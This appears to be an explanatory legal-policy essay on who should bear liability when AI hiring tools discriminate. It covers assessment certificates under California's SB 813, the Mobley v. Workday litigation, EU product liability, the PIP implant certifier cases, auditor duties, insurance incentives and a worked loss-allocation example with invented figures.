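
The case against protection rests partly on the premise that liability makes companies more careful. The Senate committee argued that a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks, and that a deployer would have a reason not to look, since it could be held liable only for intentional misconduct. This premise is weaker for hiring tools than for cars, because few rejected applicants learn enough to sue.

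Another premise is that companies can choose a lenient assessor and get the same protection. That was true of SB 813, under which certifying bodies would have competed for clients. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies and thought only a handful of organisations could qualify. Assigning assessors to clients, as the Gujarat reform did, would stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

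The last premise is that nobody else would pay the victims. A law could fix that too by creating a compensation fund, though SB 813 did not. For example, US law sharply limits lawsuits against makers of childhood vaccines, but a fund financed by a tax on each dose compensates people the vaccines injure.

Treating an assessment as evidence avoids most of these problems. Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group that opposed the bill, argued that courts can already consider whether a company met good standards. Under this approach, a thorough report helps a company more than a thin one, because the other side can point out what the assessor left out. But the reward is less certain, so fewer companies will undergo an assessment, and a jury may give any certificate too much weight. Still, while assessors lack agreed measures of bias, it seems wiser to let a court examine what the report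 says than to make its existence decisive.

In discrimination cases, an employer may be liable even if it acted carefully. US law allows "disparate impact" claims against a practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient business justification, even if nobody intended the disadvantage. In such a case, the November report would matter mainly for its figures, such as the impact ratio of 0.87.

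### Who can be sued when the tool discriminates

The employer is the obvious defendant, because it decided whom to interview. In the EU, once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. US employers remain responsible for hiring they outsource.

The leading case on vendors is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers make the decisions.

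In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley's case against Workday proceed on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent. Federal discrimination law covers "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of a traditional hiring function to Workday, which was rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She treated this function the same whether software or a person performed it.

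Lin tested the opposing view with a hypothetical. A vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers don't know it does this. They have no intent to discriminate, so unless the vendor can be liable as an agent, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination.

A further ruling in June 2026 allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under that law a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable.

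No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday argues that for most who joined, "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored or screened them. It also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

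Part of the applicants' difficulty is getting access to data. The judge who protected the bias tests also found that Workday does not legally control its customers' applicant data, but some customers had told the applicants to ask Workday for it. An independent audit with published figures would have given both sides evidence to use in their arguments.

The developer of the underlying model is harder to hold liable. Lin's reasoning depends on who received a hiring function, and a company that supplies a general-purpose model has not obviously received one. Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (DLA Piper, 2025). The developer could still argue that it did not cause the unfair scores or could not have foreseen them.

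The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person can sue the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, who could be the developer of an AI model. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if a company refuses or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. The directive does not presume that a product is free of defects because the company passed an assessment.

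Rejected job applicants will gain little from the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, so a worker whose arm was broken by a warehouse robot with faulty AI could use it. Its preamble excludes discrimination and purely financial loss as grounds for a claim in themselves, so an applicant rejected by biased software would have to rely on discrimination law.

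### The certifier of the PIP breast implants

The directive does not list assessors among the parties it makes liable, so claims against them depend on other laws. The best-known European example involves Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after French authorities exposed the fraud in 2010. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed the company.

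According to the National Law Review, TÜV Rheinland's job included auditing PIP's quality management system, examining the implant's design and carrying out surveillance once the product was on sale. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected the business records or had the implants tested. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using the wrong silicone.

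The European Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, as Irish Legal News reports in *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who end up with the device. According to the court's summary, national law determines whether a careless notified body must compensate them, as long as that law treats such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and does not make them practically impossible.

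National courts disagreed both before and after the EU ruling. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013 whether or not PIP had deceived it, while every German court to hear such a case up to 2015 ruled the other way, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. After the EU ruling, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because there was no evidence that TÜV Rheinland had grounds for suspicion. In 2020 the same court held, in a health insurer's case, that a negligent notified body can owe compensation, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, the highest court revived the claims in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the certifier negligent in 2021.

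When an assessor's duty begins only once it sees warning signs, looking for them can increase its liability. The hiring tool's assessor is more exposed to liability if it sees a complaint about career breaks and ignores it than if it never asked to see complaints. Rules can correct this by specifying where an assessor has to look. EU law, for example, now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to makers of riskier medical devices at least once every five years.

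### What auditors owe to strangers

Courts have been cautious about letting outsiders sue financial auditors. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for ordinary negligence to a lender that had relied on a client's accounts, because any number of strangers might rely on the same accounts, for any amount. In *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990), a company had bought shares in a business and then claimed that the audited accounts overstated the business's profits. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed no duty of care to someone using the accounts to decide on an investment.

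Legislators have made exceptions. In the US, investors who buy newly issued shares can sue an auditor over false figures it certified in the offering documents. They don't have to prove negligence, but the auditor isn't liable if it proves that it investigated reasonably.

In the hiring tool case, the common rule would help the employer more than the applicants. The employer might recover if the assessor knew the employer would rely on the report. The applicants never read the report, so they can't say it misled them. They would need the argument from the PIP case, that the assessment existed to protect them. Their loss is also financial, and courts are usually more willing to compensate strangers for physical injuries. In 1969, for example, a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine publisher that had given the shoes its Good Housekeeping seal.

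AI assessors have a fair reason to want a limit on their liability. If an audit earns $600,000 and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion judgment, the expected loss is $1 million, and a sensible firm would refuse the work. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would limit this risk by giving independent verification organisations immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, as Kalkar and colleagues report. Even a grossly careless organisation would be immune, and its main risk would be losing its licence.

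Four business groups have asked for nearly the opposite. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations said that AI auditors should face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. A cap on liability would fall between these positions. Germany, for instance, caps liability for simple negligence in auditing a listed company at €16 million. An AI assessor could insure against a known maximum and would still lose something by being careless.

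### Insurance as a stake in being right

Insurers that would have to pay for an assessor's mistakes have a reason to check its work. Hartford Steam Boiler has insured and inspected boilers on this basis since 1866. But unfair rejections by an AI tool are harder to notice than a boiler explosion, and can continue for years before anyone makes a claim.

Since 2018, Munich Re has offered insurance that pays if an AI system performs worse than its maker promised. In 2025 Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for losses from underperforming AI. The cover depends on Armilla's own assessment of how well the system worked at the start. Such a policy might not help with the hiring tool, because a tool that copies past managers' bias may be performing exactly as promised.

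Many American employers also have employment practices insurance, which typically covers discrimination claims. Other insurers are limiting their cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. Insurers' willingness to cover AI systems is not evidence that the insured systems cause less harm.

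The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company both issues AIUC-1 certificates and offers insurance for AI agents. Whether this makes its certificates more reliable depends on who pays the claims. If the company pays a share, it loses money when it certifies a bad agent, but if other insurers pay them all and it earns a fee on each policy, it gains by certifying more agents. An assessor's own insurance also affects its incentives. The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability cover, but insured assessors have less reason to avoid mistakes unless they pay part of each claim or their premiums rise afterwards.

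Barring claims would also weaken this check, because a liability insurer that never has to pay has no reason to ask whether the certificate was any good.

### One loss under two rules

Suppose a group of women applied to the logistics company and lost $600,000 in wages because of the penalty for career breaks. All the figures here are invented.

Under a rule that treats the November report as evidence, the applicants' lawyer points out that the assessor did not test for career breaks and ran the name test only on office jobs. The court finds the employer and the integrator liable. Their contract makes the integrator responsible for two-thirds of the award, or $400,000, and its insurer pays all but the first $50,000. The insurer considers suing the assessor but decides not to, because the assessor never claimed that the report covered career breaks. The developer pays nothing, since no employer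 had delegated any hiring to it.

If a favourable report barred all claims, the integrator could end the case by presenting it. The bar would include discrimination claims, which SB 813's original liability shield did not cover.

| Who bears the loss | Report is evidence | Report bars claims |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | $0 | $600,000 |
| Employer | $200,000 | $0 |
| Integrator | $50,000 | $0 |
| Integrator's insurer | $350,000 | $0 |
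| Developer | $0 | $0 |
| Assessor | $0 | $0 |

The middle column leaves out legal fees and assumes that the applicants find out about the penalty, sue and win. If only one group in five sued and won, applicants would still bear an average of $480,000 of each $600,000 loss. But an insurer that has paid $350,000 will probably want a test for career breaks before it renews the policy. Under the bar, only the applicants lose money, and they cannot order the test.
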